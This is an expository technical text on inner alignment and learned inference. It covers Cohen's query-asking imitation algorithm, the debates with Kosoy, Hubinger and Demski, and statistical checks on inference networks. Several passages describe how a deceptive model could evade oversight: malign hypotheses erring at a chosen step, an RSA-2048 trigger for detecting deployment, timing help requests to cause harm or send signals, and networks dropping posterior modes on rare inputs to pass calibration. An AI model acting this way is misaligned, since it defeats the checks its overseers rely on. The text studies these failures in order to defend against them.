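Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm by having it imitate a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent chooses four yes-or-no features at random, each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With four features for each of three clients, there are 3¹², or about 530,000, possible models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more probable under some other set of preferences. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone.

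The imitator was very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, a single description of the second client's tastes had nearly all the posterior weight, and it assigned a probability of 22% to a particular combination of features. The imitator used 11% because a rival description assigned that probability, although the rival's posterior weight was only about one in four million.

The proved bounds are much weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θₜ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The theorem on bad events does not constrain an event in such a run unless its probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The theorems therefore describe long-run behaviour, and the evidence that the method works in reasonable time comes from one small simulation.

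Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The first is that people have to set α below w without knowing w, and there is no general advice on how to estimate w. The second is that realisability is often infeasible, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. They suggest that a good approximation in the class might be enough if it rarely causes bad events, but they don't prove this.

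### Counting the questions

Cohen announced the result in the essay *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which describes it as a bound on what mesa-optimisers could accomplish. Much of the discussion in the comments is about the number of questions required. In the worst case, each wrong model agrees with the truth at every step but one, and no two err at the same step. Each question then eliminates only one model, so about 1/w questions are needed. One commenter guessed that w is below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person, which would make that number absurdly large.

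Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail early. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models more probable than the true one would probably predict something else. Each early question would therefore eliminate a large share of the models, and those left would mainly be ones that can predict well but deliberately err at a chosen moment.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, sketched a simpler algorithm that makes this reasoning precise. There are two possible outputs, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. The true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so the algorithm discards everything below δ at the start. Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1:

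- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or p₁ = 0, output 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or p₀ = 0, output 1.
- Otherwise, ask the person and eliminate every hypothesis that was wrong.

Removing the malign hypotheses would change the gap between p₀ and p₁ by at most ε. If the gap is larger than ε, the benign hypotheses alone would have given the same output. If all the surviving hypotheses agree, the true hypothesis agrees too.

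Suppose that ε is 10⁻³ and δ is 10⁻⁶. The algorithm asks only when the two sides are within 0.001 of each other, so each early question removes almost half of the remaining weight. Ten questions reduce the total from 1 to about 0.002, and a few more bring it close to 0.001. At most about 1,000 hypotheses with weights of 10⁻⁶ or more can share that total, and each further question eliminates at least one. The algorithm therefore needs roughly 1,000 questions. In general, the number is on the order of

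log(1/ε) + ε/δ

The commenter accepted this analysis for people who behave predictably. But if people's behaviour is partly random, the commenter expected a limit closer to ε²/δ², because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error. In the example, this limit would be about a million questions.

Kosoy also assumed that any predictor built only from benign hypotheses is safe. This assumption seems plausible for a single prediction, but Kosoy warned elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different benign hypothesis.

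The practical value of the bound depends on the ratio ε/δ. The commenter thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At a billion questions per second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 40 trillion years. A small difference between hypotheses is enough to produce such a ratio. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, a malign model whose description is only 100 bits shorter, or one part in ten billion, would have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight.

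Cohen and the commenter disagreed over whether the honest model would be shorter than the malign one, a question people also dispute about the universal prior. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a malign model contains an honest one as a component. The commenter replied that a component is not always simpler than the whole. A short program might compute a model of a person and then run it, and the whole program would then be shorter than the model inside it. The discussion didn't settle the question.

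Kosoy suggested reducing the ratio by changing the prior to one that would use a short program for the physics and a large, randomly generated machine for the rule that picks out the observer's data. An honest hypothesis would then lose little weight for needing a complicated rule. The commenter worried that attackers would exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that agents who evolved in universes that a biased prior favours would tend to share the bias and target similar universes instead of ours.

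Evan Hubinger suggested that malign models might cooperate by all copying the true model until the imitator stopped consulting it, and then erring together. Cohen answered that if α is small enough, the true model is very unlikely ever to drop out, so waiting wouldn't help the malign models.

Another commenter worked out what happens when α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ models of equal weight, and all but the true one behave well only until they can safely kill the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps just 10,000 of them, chosen arbitrarily, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the remaining models all predict the fatal action, and the imitator takes it without asking the demonstrator. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the imitator keeps every model, and the true model's disagreement is enough to make it ask.

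### Malign hypotheses and the timing of questions

Kosoy's bound limits the number of queries the algorithm makes, but not their timing. A malign hypothesis could predict correctly for a billion steps and force a query on the next one.

Abram Demski develops this objection in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. If the hypotheses are programs up to a certain length, the best general limit on how long the method takes to converge is the busy beaver function of that length. This is roughly the longest time that any program of that length can run before stopping, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A program can agree with the truth until a very long calculation finishes, and then disagree. People therefore can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has no more queries to make.

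For Demski, the deal-breaker is that malign hypotheses control when the system asks for help. They might make a self-driving car ask for guidance just as it needs to swerve. Even without an emergency, a question affects the world slightly, and a malign hypothesis could wait until the answer is likely to be poor or the interruption harmful. It might also use the pattern of questions to communicate with the outside world.

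Kosoy avoids this problem in the sketch by assuming that asking a question never makes safe behaviour unsafe, an assumption Kosoy said people should examine. The commenter who doubted the ratio asked what would happen if many safe systems all stopped to ask at once. In reply to Demski, Kosoy said that such a system would help people design a better successor, not drive cars. That would remove most of the urgent decisions, but the system could still influence the people who answer. If the restaurant imitator asks a question at a bad time, the travel agent loses little more than a few minutes.

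Demski also disputes realisability. Cohen had argued that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that, on a deliberately low estimate, 100 neurons with ten possible configurations each give 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Running enough of them to include an exact copy of the person could take 10¹⁰⁰ times the processing power of a brain.

Demski adds that a malign hypothesis might sometimes predict better than the best benign one, causing the method to eliminate the benign one. The theorem about α and w covers cases where this happens by chance, but only if the class contains the exact truth. If it contains only a good approximation, a malign hypothesis that predicts slightly better will keep gaining weight until the method eliminates the approximation. The remaining hypotheses could then agree on a wrong answer.

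This protection would not work against a malign hypothesis that acts through the physical side effects of the computation rather than through its predictions. The best defence proposed in the comments on Cohen's essay was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while they remain encrypted.

### From exact weights to samplers and networks

The theorems assume that the imitator can calculate every model's posterior weight. Hand-designed approximations lose some of the protection when they don't examine every hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has one-thousandth of the posterior and malign ones have the rest. An MCMC sampler would need about 4,600 independent draws for a 99% chance of including the true hypothesis. A variational fit that keeps a single mode would probably leave it out.

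The problem is greater for networks, and Hubinger and Kosoy debated it at length below Cohen's essay. Hubinger first objected that the paper avoided the difficulty by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Bayesian updating corresponds to the training process here, and that the models it selects could still be optimisers. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work.

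But Hubinger doubted that it would apply to real training. Gradient descent ends with one network, a little like picking the single most probable hypothesis, so there are no other hypotheses whose agreement could offer protection. Hubinger also expected developers to keep using local search because it gets better results than weighing many hypotheses with the same amount of computation.

Kosoy answered that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable number of examples whenever a sufficiently rich prior covers the truth. Developers might obtain several plausible hypotheses by training networks from different random starting points or by adding noise to the training. Hubinger replied that this wouldn't guarantee useful error bounds, and cited evidence that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly, and more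 so as they get larger. They could then all make the same dangerous error, and comparing them would not reveal it. Cohen agreed that networks might make the same errors and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Demski's essay estimates how many training runs it would take to get a safe system. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing one, about ten runs would give a good chance of getting at least one (65% for ten runs, 90% for 22). If the chance were 0.01%, it would take around 10,000 runs. But Demski thinks the runs are far from independent. Whatever makes one run unsafe probably makes the others unsafe too, so even 10,000 might not include a safe one.

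Kosoy then proposed training a single network to choose between predicting what happens next and asking for help. It would train on a huge variety of synthetic worlds, drawn from a prior that favours simple programs and limits their computing resources. An accurate prediction would score slightly higher than asking, and one that greatly overstated the probability of some outcome would score lower. This is a form of amortised inference in which the network can decline to answer.

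Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees that the trained network will pursue this reward. In Cohen's algorithm, every unaided action has to be consistent with the true model, whereas a single network has no such check. Kosoy replied that people could measure how close the network comes to the best possible score. Testing it in n synthetic worlds, each for as long as it will run after deployment, would reduce the chance of a failure to around 1/n. This requires a lot of testing, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially.

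Random testing works less well on a network that fails only when it receives a particular signal. Hubinger's example was RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A network could behave perfectly until it received the correct factors, which are easy to check by multiplication. Its trainers couldn't give it that input because they couldn't calculate the factors. A network might also use more ordinary clues, such as the date, to detect whether its training was over.

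Kosoy answered that the synthetic worlds remove the difference between training and deployment. If the prior covers the real world, the real world is one more draw from it, and the network cannot detect that this draw is special. Hubinger thought this was impossible for any competitive system, because it would need access to internet text or to the world itself, and would learn its situation from that.

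They also disagreed about which networks training would find. Kosoy argued that a malign network must know that its prediction is false, so a training process powerful enough to produce it could also produce a network that used the same knowledge to ask for help. Hubinger replied with a simple model of two planners that are identical except for their goals. A deceptive planner will behave well in training for strategic reasons with almost any goal, so its goal can be very short. An honest planner's goal has to describe everything that people want from it, which makes the goal longer and harder for a local search to find. Kosoy objected that the goal in the synthetic worlds, to predict accurately or ask, isn't complicated, and that a network can't choose to behave well only in training if it can't tell when it is being trained.

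The disagreement began over Bayesian inference and gradient descent and ended on realisability, an assumption that Cohen's theorems also need. By then, Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies in this assumption if it means that the real world is effectively a draw from the training prior, but he seriously questioned whether it could hold in practice.

Prior-data fitted networks now train much as Kosoy described, but without the option to ask. Their results show that training on synthetic data alone can produce useful predictors for tabular data, but they don't establish that it would work for open-ended tasks. Even for tabular data, the training prior often fails to cover the real data. The track sensor comes much closer to satisfying realisability. If the simulator is accurate, a real reading of 4 metres is the same input as a simulated one, so the network can't use it to detect that training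 is over.

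## Checking and correcting a learned inference network

People can test an inference network without understanding its weights, by checking whether its answers obey Bayes' rule. If they can calculate the prior and the likelihood, they can often correct the answers too. Many tests average over simulated data sets, so they miss errors on rare ones. Others use the data set of interest but examine only explanations that the network generated. The best corrections converge to the exact answer, but they can take a very long time to recover an explanation that the network leaves out.

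### Calibration on simulated data

The standard test is simulation-based calibration. On the track, someone draws a position from the prior, simulates a reading, and takes 99 draws from the network's posterior for that reading. They count how many draws lie to the left of the true position. If the posterior is exact, the true position is statistically like another draw, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Over many repetitions, the pattern of counts can show that the posteriors are too narrow, too wide or shifted to one side. Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) explain how to read these patterns in *From Mice to Trains*.

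A network that always put the object on the left would fail quickly, because in 30% of the simulations the true position would lie to the right of all 99 draws.

Passing a calibration check is weaker evidence than failing one. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that a network can pass by ignoring the data and returning the prior, because the true values are also drawn from the prior. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*. The network they tested estimated how much people differ in their responses to conflicting information. For one of these variances, its 95% intervals contained the truth in 96 of 100 test data sets, but its typical error was as large as the prior's standard deviation, so it had learned almost nothing about that variance. To catch such failures, Li, Vehtari and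 colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, recommend also plotting the estimates against the true values.

Calibration tests are also poor at finding rare errors. Suppose one data set in 100,000 triggers a serious error. The chance that 5,000 calibration runs include such a data set is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^5000, or about 5%. Even then, one odd count among 5,000 would go unnoticed. If every such error put the true position in the top 1% of counts, it would take about 400 million runs for the excess to reach twice the usual chance variation. A network whose unintended objective affected its answers only on rare inputs would almost certainly pass.

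Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, add that a calibration test doesn't cover real data that the model describes badly. They suggest treating a failed test as decisive and a passed one as provisional.

### Checking the data set in use

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the calibration test to the observed data. It draws the test positions from the network's posterior for the real reading instead of from the prior. It then simulates a second reading from each position, uses the network to compute a posterior given both readings, and repeats the same count as before. Li and colleagues note that this requires new simulations for every data set and a network trained on inputs twice as large.

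It also wouldn't reveal a missing mode. If the network puts the object on the left after a reading of 4 metres, all the test positions will be on the left, and a network that again outputs "left" will look perfectly calibrated.

A long MCMC run on the same data is a more direct check, because the chain uses the prior and likelihood and doesn't depend on the network. But the chain can miss part of the posterior too. If it starts on the left and never crosses to the right, it will agree with a network that has dropped the right-hand side. MCMC is also slow. Li and colleagues estimated that running it for all 15,000 people in a study of decision-making would take about eight days. People use networks to avoid that work, so they usually compare only a sample of the answers. If they compare 1% of them, an error in a single answer has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample.

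A cheaper check uses importance weights. The weight of an explanation x is

w(x) = p(d | x)·p(x) / q(x | d)

where q(x | d) is the probability density that the network gives to x. Bayes' rule implies that if the network's answer is exact, w(x) equals p(d) for every x. Suppose the network gives the left side a probability of 0.9 after a reading of 4 metres. Then w is 0.007/0.9, or 0.0078, on the left and 0.003/0.1, or 0.03, on the right. Both should be 0.01.

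A diagnostic called k-hat measures how extreme the largest weights are. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes how to calculate it by computing the weights of a few thousand draws from the approximate posterior and fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The shape parameter k shows how heavy the tail is, because the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k. When k is above 0.5, their variance is infinite. If the true posterior decays exponentially and the network's approximation decays three times as fast, k is 2/3.

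Yao and colleagues consider an approximation close when k-hat is below 0.5 and usable up to 0.7. Above 0.7, a reliable answer would need an impractical number of draws. They designed this use of k-hat for variational fits, but it works equally well for a network. Because k-hat applies to one data set at a time, an error that affects one data set in 100,000 is no harder to find than any other if someone calculates k-hat for every data set.

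Here too, the check fails to detect a missing mode. If the network's posterior is N(−4, 1), nearly every draw has a weight of 0.007. Because the weights are almost constant, k-hat does not flag a problem. Even the theoretical value of k is zero, because every moment of the weights is finite. The error would show up in draws near 4, but the network almost never produces them.

### Training a network to agree with itself

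The same ratio can also serve as a training signal. A self-consistency loss penalises a network when the ratio varies from one explanation to another:

C = Var[ log p(d | x) + log p(x) − log q(x | d) ]

For the network that gives 0.9 to the left, C is 0.16 if x comes from the network's own posterior. C is zero for a network that gives the correct 0.7. The formula doesn't require the true position, so people can also train on real readings, including ones the simulator doesn't produce.

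*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a ten-dimensional problem with a known answer. A standard network's posterior collapsed to almost no width once the data lay two prior standard deviations from the centre. Adding the new loss, on 32 unlabelled data sets, kept the posterior accurate even on data further out than any in training. The paper also proves that with a known likelihood, only the exact posterior minimises the loss, so the loss doesn't pull the network away from the target of ordinary training.

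The proof assumes that the ratio is constant wherever the posterior has any probability, but in the experiments the values of x came from the network's current posterior. A network that has dropped the right-hand mode therefore has a constant ratio of 0.007 at those values and a self-consistency loss of almost zero. The ordinary log loss would still penalise the omission on simulated readings, but on unusual real data there might be no signal other than the self-consistency loss.

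Kucharský and colleagues found that a self-consistency loss greatly improved comparisons between two models when the networks estimated each model's unknowns and the likelihood was available. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier that estimated the models' probabilities directly, because the loss pulled the classifier towards another network with larger errors.

### Reweighting the network's answer

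Importance weights can correct a network's answer as well as test it. Weighting each draw by w(x), instead of counting all draws equally, makes explanations the network underrated count for more.

The network described earlier gave a 1% probability of "left" for readings between 57.00 and 57.01 metres, where the correct answer is 70%. Among 2,000 draws from its posterior, about 20 will be on the left. Each of these has a relative weight of 0.7/0.01, or 70, and each draw on the right has a relative weight of 0.3/0.99, or 0.30. The total weight is about 1,400 on the left and 600 on the right, which gives 70%, typically to within about 5 percentage points. The correction doesn't depend on how rare the reading is or why the network got it wrong.

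Reweighting works only if the network's posterior is not too far from the true one. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) applied reweighting to a set of test problems. This corrected a slightly biased posterior, but other posteriors were too far from the truth to correct, and high values of k-hat identified them. One data set was borderline, with a k-hat of 0.76.

Li and colleagues combine these methods into a procedure that does more work only where it seems necessary:

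1. Compare a summary of the data with summaries of the training data. If it falls within the range of 95% of them, accept the network's answer.
2. Otherwise, reweight the draws, and accept the result if k-hat is at most 0.7.
3. If k-hat is higher, run MCMC, using the network's draws as starting points.

In the study of decision-making, the procedure accepted 13,498 of the 15,000 answers at the first step. Reweighting dealt with 827 of the remaining 1,502, and MCMC with 554 more, which left 121 unresolved. This took 11 hours, including training. On three other problems, the procedure reduced computation by a factor of about five to more than a hundred, compared with running MCMC on everything. On two of the four problems, MCMC chains needed fewer steps to settle when they started from the network's rejected answers.

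Most of the speed comes from accepting 90% of the answers without using the likelihood. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data resembling the training data may still get a poor answer, and the answers accepted at the first step were less accurate than the reweighted ones. For someone worried about an unintended objective, the first step is the weak point, because a rare trigger could lie well inside the usual range. Li and colleagues suggest reweighting every answer when the stakes are high. That takes longer, though still far less time than MCMC. In the decision-making study, reweighting 1,502 answers took 47 minutes.

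### Learned proposals with an exact acceptance step

A Metropolis–Hastings chain can use the network as its source of proposals. If each proposal y comes from the network's posterior, regardless of the current position x, the chain accepts it with probability

α(x → y) = min{ 1, w(y) / w(x) }

To see why this keeps the posterior as the target, multiply the probability of being at x by the probability of proposing y and accepting it. Because p(x | d) equals w(x)·q(x | d)/p(d), the result is

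q(x | d) · q(y | d) · min{ w(x), w(y) } / p(d)

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so the flow from x to y equals the flow back. This is detailed balance, and it holds for any q. The chain therefore preserves the posterior whether the network is well trained, badly trained or has an objective of its own. The network affects which explanations are proposed and how often, and the hand-written ratio corrects for this.

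The argument has two conditions. First, q(y | d) must be a density that can be evaluated, and the proposals must actually be drawn from it. Normalising flows meet this condition. Second, the proposals must cover the posterior, because the chain can never reach an explanation that has no chance of being proposed.

Sasli, Karnesis and colleagues (2026), in *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly*, rely on this guarantee to analyse signals such as gravitational waves. Their chain builds a signal from an unknown number of small waves, adding or removing one at a time, and a network proposes the additions. They retrain the network every 100 iterations on the chain's history without checking the network's accuracy, because the acceptance step corrects for its errors. In a test on a simulated black-hole merger, six of ten runs with the network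 met a preset stopping rule, compared with one of ten with hand-tuned proposals. The reconstructions were equally accurate. Sasli and colleagues also stress that no diagnostic can certify that a chain has converged.

### How a proposal network can mislead by omission

That warning matters because the guarantee applies to the long run. Suppose that after a reading of 4 metres, the network draws nearly all its proposed positions from the correct bell curve on the left and only one in a million from the bell curve on the right. Proposals on the left then have weights of about 0.007, while those on the right have weights of about 0.003/10⁻⁶, or 3,000.

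A chain on the left gets a proposal on the right once every million steps on average, and always accepts it. Once there, it gets a proposal on the left at almost every step but accepts each with a probability of only 0.007/3,000, or about 2.3 in a million, so it stays on the right for about 430,000 steps. Over a very long run, the chain spends 430,000/1,430,000 of its time on the right, which is the correct 30%.

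A run of 10,000 steps that starts on the left has a 99% chance of never visiting the right, yet it will look excellent. The weights on the left are nearly equal, so the chain accepts almost every proposal, and several chains that start from the network's own draws will almost certainly agree. A run that does reach the right will probably stay there until it ends.

For such a chain, a standard result limits the distance from the posterior after n steps to (1 − 1/M)^n, where M is the largest value of p(x | d)/q(x | d). Here M is 300,000, so it takes about 1.4 million steps to guarantee a distance below 0.01. *Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals* (2021) describes two ways M can fail to exist. The proposal's tails may fall off much faster than the posterior's, or training that minimises KL(q ‖ p) may have dropped a mode. Physicists who use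 normalising flows to simulate quantum fields face the same difficulty. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) explains that replacing small steps with a flow moves the problem of crossing between modes from the sampling to the training.

An omission this severe would add about 3.5 nats to the log loss used for most inference networks, so it is unlikely on common data. But the penalty would have little effect on data that training rarely covered. If a network had an unintended objective, it could make good proposals almost everywhere and leave out one side of the track only on readings where that side mattered. The acceptance step would prevent the network from making a false explanation look probable in the long run, but the network could still keep the chain from reaching a true one for longer than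 anybody runs it.

One hand-written remedy is to draw some proposals from the prior. Sasli and colleagues do this for 15% of their proposed additions, so the chain can reach every region whatever the network proposes. The same mixture on the track would reduce M from 300,000 to about 270, and about 1,200 steps would then guarantee a distance below 0.01. The prior helps much less when there are many unknowns. With ten objects on independent tracks, M could still be about 7 × 10^16 even with this mixture if the network left out one combination of sides.

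Another approach is to alternate the network's proposals with small hand-designed steps. *Machine Learning and the Future of Bayesian Computation* (2023) describes a sampler that takes about ten local steps for every network proposal. The local steps explore each mode, and the network's proposals jump between modes. According to the review, this sampler needs a starting point in every mode because the local steps are unlikely to find new ones. A network that learns from a chain's history has the same limitation, since it proposes what the chain has already found. In Sasli and colleagues' experiments, the network was slower than the hand-designed proposals at building up the signal, and it helped only once most of the components were in place.

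Particle filters can also use a network to place their particles, and they compensate by dividing each particle's weight by the network's density. With 1,000 particles and the same one-in-a-million network, there is a 99.9% chance that no particle lands on the right, and resampling cannot create one there. If a single particle lands there, it gets 99.8% of the total weight, and resampling then removes almost all the particles on the left. The estimate would be correct with enough particles, but with 1,000 it is badly wrong in either case.

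### SABI, a sampler with uncorrected learned updates

Putting a network inside a Markov chain doesn't provide this protection unless the chain also has a correction step. Stevenson and colleagues' method, semi-amortised Bayesian inference (SABI), doesn't have one. It divides a model's unknowns into blocks and updates one block at a time, given the current values of the others. Hand-written rules update some blocks, and networks update those that would otherwise take a lot of computation. The chain uses each of the networks' draws directly, without an acceptance test or weights.

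If the networks were exact, the chain would preserve the posterior. To measure their errors, let D be the KL divergence between the exact and learned updates, averaged over the posterior and added up over the learned blocks. Stevenson and colleagues proved that a chain which starts from the exact posterior is, after t rounds of updates, at a total variation distance of at most

min{ 1, √(t·D/2) }

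The bound rises with t, so more computation weakens this guarantee, whereas it improves the one for MCMC. If D is 0.00001 nats, the distance is at most 7% after 1,000 rounds and 22% after 10,000. Beyond 200,000 rounds, the bound is uninformative.

They also proved that the chain can settle far from the posterior even when D is small. A version of their counterexample has two switches, A and B. Under the posterior, B is on only 2% of the time, and when it is on, A is on half the time. The hand-written update for B is exact, and so is the learned update for A when B is off. But when B is on, the learned update turns A on with probability 99.99% instead of 50%. Since B is nearly always on when A is, the two switches then keep each other on. The average error D is only 0.077 nats, but the chain ends up with B on 98% of the time. With more extreme numbers, D can be arbitrarily small while the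 chain's distribution is almost entirely wrong.

In ordinary amortised inference, an error on rare inputs affects only those inputs. But the network's earlier outputs help determine its later inputs in an uncorrected chain, so an error can lead the chain to the very inputs the network gets wrong. Running the chain for longer does not remove this bias, but an acceptance step would.

Stevenson and colleagues found much smaller errors in practice. They first compared SABI with Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that draws each block from its exact conditional distribution, on a model of 256,416 pupils' mathematics scores with 21,757 unknowns. The two samplers agreed closely on the nine overall parameters, where a classifier trained to tell their draws apart was right 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given all the unknowns, the classifier was right 76.4% of the time. Gibbs sampling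 was also 10.4 times faster. The model served as a test of accuracy because its exact updates take little compute.

The second comparison was with NUTS, a widely used MCMC sampler that follows the slope of the log-density, on a model of hourly bicycle hires in New York. With 100 or 200 stations, SABI produced more than three times as many effective draws per second as NUTS. Its overall estimates differed from those of NUTS by at most 0.26 posterior standard deviations. But the classifier distinguished the two methods' full sets of draws perfectly, probably because SABI's estimates of how much each station's counts vary had a small, consistent bias. On all 1,427 stations, SABI took 157 minutes. One version of the NUTS model needed more memory than the computer had, and the researchers stopped another after a day.

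SABI is therefore inexact, but it gives answers to problems that NUTS could not finish on the same machine. That trade-off may be a good one in statistics, where a small bias in a station's variability does little harm. SABI would be a poor way to contain a network with an unintended objective, because each draw goes directly into the result.

### When nobody can calculate the likelihood

Reweighting and exact acceptance both need p(d | x), which many scientific simulators don't provide. Stevenson and colleagues' third application, a model of decisions under conflicting information, doesn't provide it, so they could test SABI only on simulated people whose true parameters they knew. SABI's 95% intervals contained the true value between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the parameter. Jedhoff and colleagues also lacked p(d | x) in all three of their main experiments, which included a simulation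 of how mice pass gut bacteria to one another. To compare their method with MCMC, they had to build a simplified example with a known likelihood.

A second network can estimate the missing quantity. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) reweights the draws with a learned ratio and tests calibration on simulations concentrated near the observed data. Raising a parameter λ above 1 widens that region, but a failure at λ = 1 still indicates a problem near the observed data, even if the wider test passes. These local tests are more relevant than an average over the whole prior, but the correction is only as reliable as the network that computes the ratio.

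Self-consistency weakens in a similar way. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case where one network always returns the prior and another treats all data as equally likely. Together they satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly, but both are useless. Kucharský and colleagues reduce this risk by training only one network with the self-consistency loss, while the other learns from simulations alone. In an earlier version of that study, the gains without a known likelihood were limited and inconsistent.

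Prior-data fitted networks are even harder to correct. The leading ones lack a usable likelihood. They also average over explanations before answering, so there is no proposed explanation to reweight. Scientist AI's Explainer does propose explanations, but a learned network evaluates them, so there is no hand-written ratio for correcting the result.
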